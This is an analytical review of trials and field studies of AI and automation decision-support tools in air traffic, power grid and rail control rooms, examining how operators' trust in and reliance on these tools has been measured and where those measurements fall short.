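Participants liked the idea of a clear boundary, with DIRC in charge of all aircraft above 36,500 feet, because it left no doubt about who was responsible for what, but they found it awkward in an emergency. They also wanted to handle complex situations themselves because they did not expect the digital controller to solve them. This would leave the human with the most difficult work, much as Bainbridge foresaw.

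CODA, another European project, tried to divide work between the controller and an AI assistant according to the controller's condition. Its software predicts upcoming traffic and tasks, and uses brain signals to estimate workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. When it predicts a problem, it proposes transferring certain flights to the assistant. The controller must approve the transfer at a low level of autonomy, while at a high level the system makes the transfer automatically and the controller can take the flights back.

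Four controllers tested the AI system in Madrid in March 2025, with traffic that rose steadily, fell steadily or came in two sudden peaks. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to unfamiliarity with the system and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI was handling. The trial found no measurable effect on the number of flights passing through the sector. Bonelli does not say how large the improvements were, and with four participants, one person's unusual results could change any of them.

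CODA's software forecast stress and vigilance less accurately than workload and fatigue. A wrong forecast could lead the software to take flights from a controller who was coping well, or leave them with one who was not. Bonelli does not report how controllers reacted to wrong forecasts. The paper names accurate calibration of trust as one of the main conditions for good teamwork, so an obvious next step would be a trial with deliberately wrong forecasts.

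ASTRA acts earlier than CODA. It predicts up to an hour ahead where traffic will become unusually complex, and proposes changes of level, speed or route to prevent this. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with controllers, their supervisors and the staff who manage traffic flow. ASTRA's solutions reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and safety, and in most cases saved fuel. The paper's summary does not give the size of these effects or mention any deliberate errors. Participants liked the concept but asked for more realistic scenarios and better integration and coordination. The long lead time gives staff time to examine a proposal properly, but a forecast for an hour ahead is also more prone to error.

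### Rare errors, long use and volunteers

A reliable tool will seldom make an error during an experiment unless researchers plant one. The 32 controllers in MAHALO's analysis received 576 pieces of advice in total. A tool that gave wrong advice once in 1,000 times would have a 56% chance of making no errors in an experiment of that size. If researchers plant many errors, controllers soon learn to check everything, which is not how they would treat a tool that had worked for months. Planting one error at the end of each session avoids this but yields only one observation per person. If eight of 32 controllers accepted the wrong advice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 43%.

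Short sessions also cannot test most of what human-factors theory predicts about long use. MUFASA's scenarios lasted two minutes, and ARTIMATION kept each person for less than an hour and a half, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. Such sessions also cannot show whether the preference for familiar advice fades once a tool has a good record, which matters for any plan to introduce a tool by having it imitate controllers. With longer use, the workload that CODA left unchanged might fall, and the early enthusiasm for a new display might wear off.

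The simulated work was simpler too. In MUFASA, all aircraft flew at one level, so controllers could not use a climb or descent to solve a conflict. In MAHALO, they sent instructions by data link and did not have to speak to pilots. A tool that reduces effort under these conditions may compete with the radio for controllers' attention in a real sector.

Participants in the MUFASA studies were volunteers, who may be more curious about new automation than their colleagues. They also knew that no aircraft was at risk. This could make them more willing to accept advice, as the experienced Swedish controllers did, or more willing to reject a workable solution because following a personal preference has no consequences in a simulator. Controllers on duty have to justify their decisions, and researchers cannot tell from volunteers alone which of these tendencies would disappear.

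## Operator trials in electricity and rail control rooms

Volunteers in a simulator may behave differently from staff on duty. TenneT reduced this problem when it evaluated GridOptions, its tool for planning how to relieve overloaded lines. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part in their own control room. Rail trials have involved more people and many more decisions, but they provide less evidence about whether dispatchers trust a tool's advice.

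### How GridOptions finds its plans

GridOptions covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, where operators can reconfigure nine substations. On the evening before each day, operators check whether the forecast flows would overload any line. If so, the tool offers switching plans, each of which gives a grid layout for every time step of the following day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the search in five steps:

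1. The software calculates the load on each line for every permitted layout and time step, both with all equipment working and after the loss of any one element. Permitted layouts have at most three open couplers. A simplified form of the power-flow equations makes this fast enough.
2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the longest stretches of the day, and makes sure that each time step has several to choose from.
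3. It treats the day as a map, in which each point is a layout at a particular time and each move to the next time step has a cost. A route-finding algorithm then looks for the cheapest way through the day.
4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, including the best on each goal. About 20 to 30 plans remain.
5. It recalculates the loads for these plans with the full power-flow program that TenneT uses in daily operation.

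The objective function in the third step combines five goals. Two are to keep line loads low when all equipment is working and to keep them low after a piece of equipment is lost. The other three keep the plan simple by limiting how often switching takes place, how many couplers are open, and how much changes between one layout and the next. The software tries many random weightings of these goals and keeps the best plans for each weighting.

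As a simplified example, suppose that leaving the grid alone gives a loading score of 40, one switching action reduces it to 20, and three actions reduce it to 12. If each action adds a penalty of 2, the totals are 40, 22 and 18, so three actions are best. If each adds 5, the totals are 40, 25 and 27, so one action is best. If each adds 25, doing nothing is best. In line with evaluative AI, the tool would show all three plans and let the operator decide how much switching is justified to reduce the load.

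The operator first sees a table that shows, for each plan and hour, the highest line load, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark high loads. The operator can then view the load on every line for a chosen hour, or a drawing of the switches in a substation. On one example day, keeping every coupler closed would have caused overloads for many hours, while switching two substations in the morning removed nearly all of them. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

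TenneT first put a more limited version into service. The full search took too long to run every evening, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each day before using any. The developers therefore ran the search on past days, discussed the results with operators and drew up a shortlist of plans, which they could update about once a month. Each evening the tool only recalculated the loads for those plans. Operators can judge a familiar plan quickly, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. Operators' trust in such a version would also depend partly on their own earlier review of the plans.

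### Eight operators and six scores

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of testing with eight operators. In the first, all eight answered a questionnaire about trust and acceptance and worked through 11 small tasks. In the second, the researchers recorded three of them carrying out a few broader tasks in their own way. These three then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

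| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Confidence in AI tools and willingness to use this one daily |
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Completion of the 11 tasks, with or without help |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Agreement with ten statements about ease of use |
| Workload | 0 | 3 | Ratings of demand, effort, frustration and performance |
| Match with design | 100 | 3 | Whether operators took the steps the designers expected |
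| Consistency | 99.3 | 3 | How similar the operators' steps were |

None of the eight operators failed a task. Four needed no help, two had questions only about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The eight were the whole user group, so the task score describes that group well, but it is a weaker guide to how regional operators or operators in another country would perform.

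The trust score is harder to interpret because the questionnaire asked partly about AI tools in general, which the operators had little experience with. They were neutral about relying on AI, differed over how much transparency they needed, and were positive about its potential to support their work. These answers do not show whether the operators believed a particular switching plan.

The usability and workload ratings come from only three operators. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and a third with weaker results as a check. All three rated demand, effort and frustration very low. These ratings show that the tool was easy to operate in a test session, but not how it would affect workload during an evening with several faults. The operators gave their least favourable usability ratings,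 3 to 4 out of 5, to how well the tool was integrated.

The two new measures in the last rows of the table come from the recordings. Operators followed the path the designers had planned, from finding the overloaded hours to comparing plans and checking the details, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches a plan would move. Skipping it saves time, but the drawing is where they would notice a plan that differed from the one they remembered. An operator who stopped to question a doubtful plan would lower both scores, so a perfect match with the planned path does not necessarily mean safer decisions.

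The evaluation has three main limits. TenneT's developers took part in it, and operators may rate a tool generously when colleagues built it with their help. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same operators would have scored TenneT's earlier methods. Finally, the tool never gave them poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with weaker solutions. They also point out that operators with a low workload have time to check the AI, so results could differ under stress.

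### One participant with a neural network

An earlier American trial, reported in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), did include a comparison. It tested an early prototype called ACAT at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). ACAT supports contingency analysis, which operators use to check that the grid meets the N-1 rule. An algorithm compares the grid with known stable states and proposes actions to bring it closer to one of them. A neural network then checks whether those actions would cause new problems.

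The trial had one participant, partly because of COVID-19 restrictions. After a training session, the participant solved seven problems on a standard simulated grid, both with and without ACAT, over parts of three days. The researchers measured the time taken, the amount of change to the grid, any remaining violations of its limits, and heart rhythm. After each run, the participant rated their workload and their trust in ACAT or, if they had worked without it, in the written operating procedures.

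In five of the seven scenarios, trust in ACAT averaged between 1.73 and 2.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. The participant had practical reasons for trusting ACAT less. It identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. It often proposed cutting off customers' supply, which operators treat as a last resort, and the participant solved every problem without doing so. It did not propose other common remedies, such as switching lines. Understanding its advice took longer than solving the problem without it, so the participant avoided the tool in many of the runs where it was available.

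The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, but solved one of those three from memory. In the scenario where Wenskovitch and colleagues think ACAT helped most, the participant took almost twice as long with the tool but made much smaller changes to the grid, with a penalty score of 182 compared with 369 without it. The participant's trust in ACAT still stayed low, perhaps too low, although practice may explain part of the improvement, since a repeat without the tool scored 285. In four other scenarios the penalty was higher with ACAT, so the participant's caution seems reasonable.

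One participant tested a solution that removed every violation, but left out a step when carrying it out, confident that fewer actions would be enough, and violations remained. This mistake had little to do with trust in the tool. Lee and See's theory treats confidence in one's own ability as a separate influence on reliance, and a trial that measures only trust in the machine will not detect it.

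The two workload measures also disagreed. Questionnaire scores were much the same with and without ACAT, but heart rhythm suggested that the participant was working harder with the tool in three scenarios and less hard in one. Heart rhythm from one person is a noisy measure, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about TenneT's workload score of zero, which came from the same type of questionnaire.

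The team later developed its scoring methods further. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 57% of scenarios, a person working with the tool needed no more adjustment of the grid than a person alone. This is weak support for using the tool, because the person did better without it in the other 43%. The paper also reports that a person with the tool needed less adjustment than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, which supports keeping a person in charge of it. Project staff presented the work at several conferences in 2022 and 2023, according to PNNL's *Black Lightning* page.

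### Operators who shape the plans

GridOptions lets operators compare plans, but they cannot give it an idea of their own and ask for something better. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), a study by TU Delft and TenneT, presents a design that would let them do this. The study began with two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. Their reasoning depended heavily on how much time they had and how reliable the forecast was. A day ahead, there is plenty of time but the forecast is uncertain, while in real time the problem is clear but urgent.

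The researchers designed a different form of cooperation for each timescale:

- **A day ahead**, the operator picks two weather forecasts that lead to different overloads and asks for plans for each. The operator then tells the AI to test each forecast's plans against the other, in search of one that works for both.
- **During the day**, the operator fixes the layout of one substation that appears in most of the good plans, and asks the AI to find the best change at a second. If some overload remains, the operator fixes both and asks for a third. The result is a series of steps that the operator can take only as far as the actual flows require.
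- **After a sudden fault**, the operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes, so that the AI can quickly return a usable plan.

In each case the operator uses their knowledge to narrow the search. They should find the result easier to understand because they built part of it, and they stay practised in thinking about the grid. But their mistakes also have more influence. If the best remedy for a fault lies outside the region they chose, the AI can't find it, and they may wrongly conclude that no better plan exists. A tool could guard against this by running an unrestricted search in the background.

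The proposed screen shows expected congestion from the present to 48 hours ahead. It shows the operator's saved plans below this, lined up with the hours they affect. It also keeps a record of each search and the earlier plan it built on, which Koster and colleagues include because operators could soon have more results than they can track. After the operator adopts a plan, the system would keep testing it against new forecasts and warn the operator if it stopped working well.

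*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the master's thesis behind the design, also includes helping operators to reflect and learn among the aims. The screen is a prototype based on evidence from the two sessions about what operators need. Koster and colleagues do not report a trial in which operators used it. Such a trial could compare the prototype with the current GridOptions and record how often each version led operators to a plan that still worked when the forecast was wrong.

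### Dispatching advice at Deutsche Bahn

DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's rail infrastructure company in Germany, has been trying out its dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, in daily traffic since 2020. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how it works. The software takes a snapshot of the trains and tracks in an area and searches for the combination of routes, speeds and train orders that causes the least delay at passenger stops, with some trains given priority. It usually plans about 20 minutes ahead and has 60 seconds to find an answer. It discards any result that it cannot prove to be within 10% of the best possible one. Machine learning only supplies hints that speed up the search.

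The company chose optimisation partly for transparency. It must treat all train operators fairly, and the 10% limit gives it an objective measure of a solution's quality. Engineers would find it hard to explain why a learned model had favoured one operator's train. But this transparency mainly serves the company and its regulator. The dispatcher sees a short recommendation, such as letting one train overtake another, with the location, the trains involved and the time left to act.

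During the pilots, the advice has appeared in a separate window. The dispatcher reads it, finds the trains on the main control screen, decides whether the advice makes sense, and telephones the signaller who will carry it out. Zieger and Richta say that dispatchers therefore leave some recommendations unused, especially when many conflicts arise at once. The company most wants the tool to help in these situations. Low use under pressure could be mistaken for distrust when the dispatcher has no time for another telephone call. The company plans to put the advice on the main screen and replace most calls with an accept or reject button by the end of 2027, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*.

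In a conference presentation, Richta (2025) reported how often trains around Frankfurt and Hanau joined a shared line in the order the tool recommended. The company's analysts counted 7,183 cases (about 70%) in which the recommendation was followed and 3,048 in which it was not. When trains ran as the tool proposed, their timekeeping improved by about 100 seconds on average, although the effect varied widely between locations.

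The number of decisions is impressive, but the analysts appear to have inferred reliance from how the trains ran. When two trains approach a junction there are only two possible orders, and a dispatcher who never looked at the tool would often choose the recommended one. Let q be the share of cases in which the dispatcher would have chosen that order anyway, and r the share of the remaining cases in which the advice changes the decision. Assuming that advice never puts a dispatcher off a choice it agrees with,

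match rate = q + (1 − q)r.

With a match rate of 70%, r is 40% if q is 50%, about 14% if q is 65%, and zero if q is 70%. A 70% match rate could therefore mean that the advice has substantial influence or none. DB InfraGO could estimate q by running the software for a few weeks without showing its advice and counting how often the trains still run as it advises.

The 100 seconds also need careful interpretation, because dispatchers may follow the advice mainly in simple situations, where trains would have recovered time anyway. A fairer test would be to use the tool only on randomly chosen days and compare total delay with the other days.

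Signallers have begun to use the system directly. It sends its advice to the signal box on parts of the line between Munich and Lindau that no dispatcher monitors, and Richta says that this use increased during the summer of 2025. Deutsche Bahn has a separate tool for managing suburban trains during disruptions. The company's *Artificial intelligence at DB* calls the tool's pilot in Stuttgart successful and says that Deutsche Bahn is also introducing it in the Rhine-Main and Munich networks.

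### A Dutch simulation with 26 staff

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a rail trial that did measure trust, using a simulator of the busy line through Schiphol Airport. The participants were 13 traffic controllers (who set routes and talk to drivers), 6 network controllers (who reroute or cancel trains) and 7 drivers. Each team handled the same delays and disruptions twice, in the morning with today's system and in the afternoon with every train driving itself between stations under a driver's supervision.

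Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day (p = 0.045). Workload rose in the session with delayed trains, from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers. In the session with larger disruptions, the difference was not significant. Participants said the afternoon was easier because they already knew the scenarios. This familiarity should have reduced their workload, so the order of the sessions probably doesn't explain the increase, although tiredness and software faults might.

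Controllers traced the extra work to a mismatch between the system and their jobs. Dutch traffic controllers currently deal with small delays locally, without changing the official timetable. A self-driving train follows the planned times in the system, so a network controller has to change the plan whenever a train is late. The traffic management software displayed the self-driving trains' expected arrival times but did not detect or solve conflicts. Traffic and network controllers concluded that it was not acceptable for operational use in this form.

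The fall in trust may have been a sensible response to an unfinished system. The system gave no rescheduling advice, so the trial cannot show how dispatchers would respond to such advice. It also cannot show whether their trust matched the system's performance, because technical faults interrupted some sessions and the researchers left out the performance data. The area was also unfamiliar to 8 of the 13 traffic controllers and all the network controllers.

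AI4REALNET should eventually address the question of advice more directly. According to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, the project has two rail cases: rescheduling by human dispatchers with AI assistance, and fully automated rescheduling. However, CORDIS's report on the project's work up to September 2025 gives no results from rail staff.

### What each measure reveals about trust

The two rail trials are larger than the electricity trials, but neither measured operators' trust in advice they had received. The Dutch controllers rated their trust without receiving advice, and the German dispatchers, who did receive advice, did not rate their trust.

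| Trial | Size | Trust rating | Evidence of reliance on advice | Comparison without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | 8 operators | 69.2 out of 100 | None reported | No |
| ACAT | 1 participant | Below written procedures in most scenarios | Participant often avoided the tool | Yes |
| Dutch simulation | 19 controllers, 7 drivers | Fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 | No advice given | Yes |
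| ADA-PMB | 10,231 recommendations | None reported | About 70% matched what happened | No |

Usability questionnaires are the least informative about trust. They measure the effort of using a tool, which affects how much operators rely on it whether or not they believe its advice. ACAT's numbered locations and ADA-PMB's telephone calls both discouraged use by adding effort. A high usability score rules out one possible explanation for disuse, but it does not show whether the tool's plans are good.

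Task success shows whether operators can find and read the information they need to judge a plan. In the GridOptions test, the researchers defined the correct steps beforehand, so an operator could complete all 11 tasks without judging whether a plan was sound. Adding a task with a hidden fault, such as a plan that relies on a switch out of service for maintenance, would make the exercise a test of calibrated trust.

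Trust questionnaires measure attitudes directly, but a single score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The ACAT participant rated even the official procedures only about 3 out of 5, though these were also new to the participant. TenneT's operators might have rated their existing forecasts or manuals below 69.2, or well above it. Asking them to rate these as well would take a few extra minutes.

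Observed reliance is the measure closest to what matters in a control room, because it records what people do when trains or power lines depend on their actions. But it reflects time pressure, convenience and coincidence as well as trust, and it measures calibration only when researchers also know which advice was good. If 90% of ADA-PMB's advice were good, dispatchers who followed 78% of the good advice and none of the bad would have a rate of about 70%, the same as dispatchers who followed 70% of the good and bad advice alike.

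Grid operators could separate these cases more easily than railways, because they can recalculate line loads afterwards from the actual flows. Viebahn and colleagues already propose checking GridOptions' plans against real-time data, since day-ahead forecasts are often wrong. If TenneT also recorded which plan the operators chose each evening, and what they would have done without the tool, it could see whether operators tend to reject the plans that turn out badly.

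## Observations of automation in daily use

Operators can use, ignore or work around a system in daily service, where no researcher is setting them a task. Their behaviour there is better evidence of reliance than their behaviour in a trial, but it is harder to interpret because researchers cannot replay a working day without the system. Some accounts also come from the companies that own the systems.

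### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Electricity generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Forecasts of weather and demand are never exact, so Swissgrid makes up the difference with balancing energy, which suppliers offer at short notice. Its operators must estimate how large the gap will become and then buy in the most favourable market. On busy days they often lack the time to analyse all their data.

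The Optimizer, which grew out of several master's theses, predicts how much balancing energy the grid will soon need and selects the cheapest offers. According to Swissgrid, the first version only advised operators, and they hardly used it. They had been activating balancing energy for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. The tool also took a lot of time to use. The company brought interns into the control room to help, and operators used it more. The teams involved then agreed to let the software carry out its own recommendations, and they put this "autopilot" into service between January and May 2025. Operators regularly check the results afterwards.

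Swissgrid's operators largely ignored the tool's advice, yet it became a routine part of their work once it could act without their confirmation. This is puzzling because a cautious designer would expect operators to trust a tool's advice before they let it act alone.

Effort explains part of this. To follow the advice, operators had to find time to read it, judge it and activate the energy, and the tool was most useful when they had the least time. Distrust was probably not the only obstacle, since a few interns made a considerable difference.

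The autopilot also changed what happens when the operator does nothing, so the default determines the outcome when operators are too busy to answer. Suppose an operator has time to act on the advice in two cases out of ten and would object to it in one. The tool would have a usage rate of 20% as an adviser and 90% as an autopilot, even though the operator's opinion of it is the same. MUFASA's comparison of these two defaults could not show this effect, because its controllers nearly always answered in time.

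The rise in use is therefore poor evidence that operators came to trust the Optimizer. Swissgrid says the project's shared goal was the highest possible usage rate, which is different from calibrated trust.

Decisions about balancing energy may suit an autopilot better than most other control room decisions. They are frequent, and operators can usually correct a poor one by activating more or less energy a little later. Operators can also compare the cost with other offers afterwards. None of this holds for a switching action that overloads a neighbouring line. Checking balancing decisions afterwards can improve the tool's later choices, but it cannot take back energy that Swissgrid has already bought. Operators who only check results also get less practice at balancing the grid by hand, which is one of the ironies of automation that Bainbridge described.

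Swissgrid's own account gives no figures for savings, errors or interventions. Useful figures would include the cost of balancing similar gaps before and after May 2025, and how often operators stop the autopilot. An occasional shift without the autopilot would show whether operators can still do the work themselves.

### Topology tools at 13 grid operators

*Network Topology Optimisation*, a study by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), examines how other companies use software to choose grid layouts. GridOptions is software of this kind. The study draws on interviews with nine grid operators and six software suppliers, and counts 13 operators with such tools in live use. None of the suppliers' live products had been in use for more than three years.

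In most of these companies, a support team rather than the control room runs the simulations, usually hours or a day ahead, and passes advice to the operators by hand. NESO found that the tools' screens were underdeveloped for control room use and that the software was not connected to the systems operators use to monitor and control the grid. Most suppliers therefore had to build and maintain a separate model of the network. If the two models differ, for example because a line is out for repair in only one of them, the tool may recommend a layout that does not suit the real grid.

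NESO also reports that, contrary to assumptions, operators are "not apprehensive" about AI that helps with their tasks. This fits the Swiss experience, in which inconvenience seems to have mattered at least as much as fear of the technology. But NESO's finding summarises interviews with organisations, which are weaker evidence than a representative survey of control room staff. People may also be relaxed about a tool because someone else runs it and checks the results first.

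The reviewed tools cover only part of an operator's problem. None could deal automatically and accurately with line loads, voltage and stability together on a large grid. Like GridOptions, most use simplified equations first and a full calculation afterwards. According to NESO, the simplified results are typically within 1% to 2% of the full ones, but errors can reach about 25%. NESO also notes that the software works with much less context than operators have. An operator who rejects a layout may be doing so because of information the software lacked.

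The review also gives reason to doubt that compromise works, because carrying out only part of the best set of switching actions may bring none of the expected benefit. An operator who accepts three actions out of four could end up with a worse grid than one who refuses them all. The screen that TU Delft and TenneT designed avoids this problem by searching for one change at a time, so that each step is useful by itself.

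The main reason for persisting is financial. British balancing costs came to £2,506 million in 2023/24. Operators there already use one switching action, or occasionally two, to relieve congestion. NESO estimates that considering two or three together could save another 1% to 3%. It equates this to £75 million a year, which is the figure for 3%; 1% would be about £25 million. University studies suggest savings of up to half of congestion costs, but these savings depend on long simulations and more simultaneous actions than an operator could carry out. In North America, one supplier's advisory tool saved $100 million in congestion costs. This is good evidence that the advice had value, but it does not show how often operators followed it or whether they rejected the right plans.

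### British signallers and Automatic Route Setting

Railway signallers in Britain have worked with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) since the 1980s. ARS uses the timetable to set a path for each train as it arrives in the signaller's area. When trains run late, its algorithms determine which goes first. In normal conditions, it can handle every timetabled train. Separate interlocking equipment prevents both ARS and signallers from setting conflicting routes.

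ARS acts unless the signaller intervenes, so it resembles Swissgrid's autopilot more than an advisory system such as Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB. Signallers can switch it off completely or for one section of track, or set a route themselves before it does. It does not show them which route it will set next, so they have to predict that from experience.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied how signallers' trust in ARS related to what they did at work. They observed each of eight workstations in four signalling centres three times, from 4.30 to 6 pm. Every five seconds, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the system, such as "I understand how ARS works", on a five-point scale.

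| Activity | Average share of time | Range across observations |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Quiet time (talking, reading, making tea) | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The signallers differed widely even at the same workstation, at the same time of day and with almost the same trains. One did not use ARS at all. Because traffic was so similar, Balfe and colleagues attribute most of the variation in monitoring and intervention to the individual. However, one signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on two trouble-free days, intervened far more on one day than on the other. A single 90-minute observation may therefore reflect a person's habits less reliably than this explanation requires.

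The signallers never stopped watching for long. The longest absence from a workstation was just under three minutes, and the longest period at the desk without any signalling activity was about four and a half. Signallers alternated between sitting up to watch closely, typically for 13 seconds, and leaning back, typically for 27. They often intervened after leaning back, so they were evidently still taking in information. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this is an efficient way to allocate attention. It may help explain how signallers keep watch well beyond the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. But the signallers knew that someone was recording their behaviour, and they were observed in the late afternoon on a busy railway, when it is easier to stay alert than in the middle of a quiet night.

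### Understanding and reliability

Overall trust in ARS was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted it. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves. They still kept it switched on, which suggests that people can rely on a system every day for the jobs it does well without trusting it in general.

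To relate trust to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least reported more trust and were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. The groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, whereas laboratory studies had consistently found reliability to matter most.

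The conclusion goes further than the data. Every signaller in the study worked with the same kind of system and agreed that it did well in normal running, so its reliability cannot explain why some intervened more than others. If ARS had often sent trains the wrong way, reliability would surely have become the most important factor. The study supports the narrower claim that, among experienced people who use the same reasonably reliable system, those who feel they understand it intervene less.

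The sample was also small for the number of questions. Nineteen statements compared across three activities (monitoring, intervening and quiet time) give 57 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. The researchers found nine significant results, all in the direction they had predicted. That is more than expected by chance, but the statements overlap so much that the nine results are not separate findings.

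Cause and effect could run either way. A signaller who understands ARS can predict that it will make a sensible choice, and so leaves it alone. But a signaller who always sets the route first never finds out what ARS would have done, and so doesn't learn to understand it. Lee and See described this loop between use and trust.

The questionnaire measured how well signallers thought they understood the system, but nobody tested whether they were right. The signallers who intervened least were also more inclined to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not display the route it is about to set. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a generally favourable view of the system. A better test would stop the display just before ARS acts, ask the signaller which route it will set, and compare the answer with what ARS does.

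Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to have confidence in ARS even when they were uncertain about one of its decisions. This could be calibrated trust, since the system worked well on most of those afternoons, or complacency. To tell which, researchers would have to record how good each ARS decision was and how the signaller responded.

### Working around the system

Signallers rarely switch off automatic route setting (ARS) completely, and generally do so only in extreme disruption. Brief interventions are much more common. A signaller who expects ARS to send a late freight train ahead of a passenger train can set the passenger train's route early, or switch ARS off at that junction until the passenger train has passed. These interventions take about eight seconds on average, but the signaller has to anticipate the problem.

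In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson summarise earlier interviews in which signallers said that automatic route setting (ARS) meant less physical work but possibly more mental work, because they had to think ahead of the system to control it. The earlier research also found that ARS did not reduce workload when trains were late or equipment failed. Human-factors researchers call this "clumsy automation", meaning automation that helps most when the operator has little to do and least when the operator is overloaded.

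The same paper reports an experiment that partly contradicts those interviews. Experienced signallers worked in a realistic simulator with ARS, with a simpler system that sent trains along fixed paths, and by hand. The more automation they had, the lower they rated their workload, both in normal running and during disruption. Results also varied least between signallers when they used ARS. The simulator allowed a fair comparison with manual work, which is not possible on the live railway because signallers cannot repeat the same traffic under each system. However, a planned disruption may be simpler than a real one, in which the timetable that ARS follows no longer matches what railway staff are trying to do. The fixed-path system also brought much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost and complexity, and signallers can predict it easily.

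Some complaints about ARS concern conformance. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* recalls that signallers have complained that it does not do what they would have done. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove collision, witnesses described how the system's ingenious routing could make life difficult for drivers at Paddington, who might be sent on an unexpected route through a complicated station approach. A safe and efficient route can still unsettle the driver, who is usually not the person designers provide explanations for.

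Workarounds can have unintended effects. At Witham, drivers had complained that signals on the way into the station cleared late, and trains due to stop there came to run under the "non-stopping" setting. Rail Engineer reports that signallers did not know how this affected the warning time at a nearby level crossing. They understood the setting well enough to solve the immediate problem, which is the kind of understanding most studies of transparency would measure, but they did not understand its effect on connected equipment.

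### How UK air traffic controllers judge their tools

Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield, who study work by observing it, found that air traffic controllers form much of their trust together (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025, in *Trustworthy AI*). Questionnaires, by contrast, measure trust as one person's opinion of one system. Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers, and spoke with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which also produced the agents Hawk and Falcon.

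One of the tools Procter and Rouncefield describe predicts conflicts between aircraft. A controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding out the spurious ones. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and that experience had shown where to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield call these areas of higher and lower reliability "trust contours". The idea is close to what Lee and See call resolution and specificity, but the ethnography also describes how controllers learn the contours at work.

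Air traffic controllers learn much of how they use automation from colleagues. UK controllers belong to a "watch", a group that shares a shift pattern. Members look at one another's screens and discuss why someone used a shortcut or ignored a warning. Different watches use the same equipment in different ways. An average trust score for a whole centre could therefore hide two groups with different habits, and a new tool might succeed with one watch and fail with another for reasons that have little to do with its design.

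Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, distinguish trust in colleagues, in institutions and in technology. A controller who hands an aircraft to a familiar, experienced colleague may leave more unsaid and use a shortcut that gets the aircraft through faster. With a newly qualified colleague, the controller works more formally and states every intention. Trust in institutions lets a controller work safely with a stranger, because both have passed the same training and assessment. Controllers continually adjust how they work with a colleague according to how busy that colleague looks and how the shift is going.

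Controllers learn in training never to rely on a tool alone when making a decision. When they doubt a tool, they compare it with another, consider how it works, or recall a case in which it misled somebody. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak.

That conclusion is persuasive for the tools they observed, but it depends on controllers being right about the tools' weak spots, which observation and interviews cannot establish. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 alerts, 500 of them false, and a controller dismisses all the false alerts and two real ones. The controller is right in 99.6% of dismissals and will reasonably feel very skilled at spotting false alarms. A researcher might spend weeks in the operations room without seeing either mistake. Other safeguards would normally catch such mistakes,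 but the only way to measure how often they occur is to use records that link each dismissed alert to what the aircraft later did.

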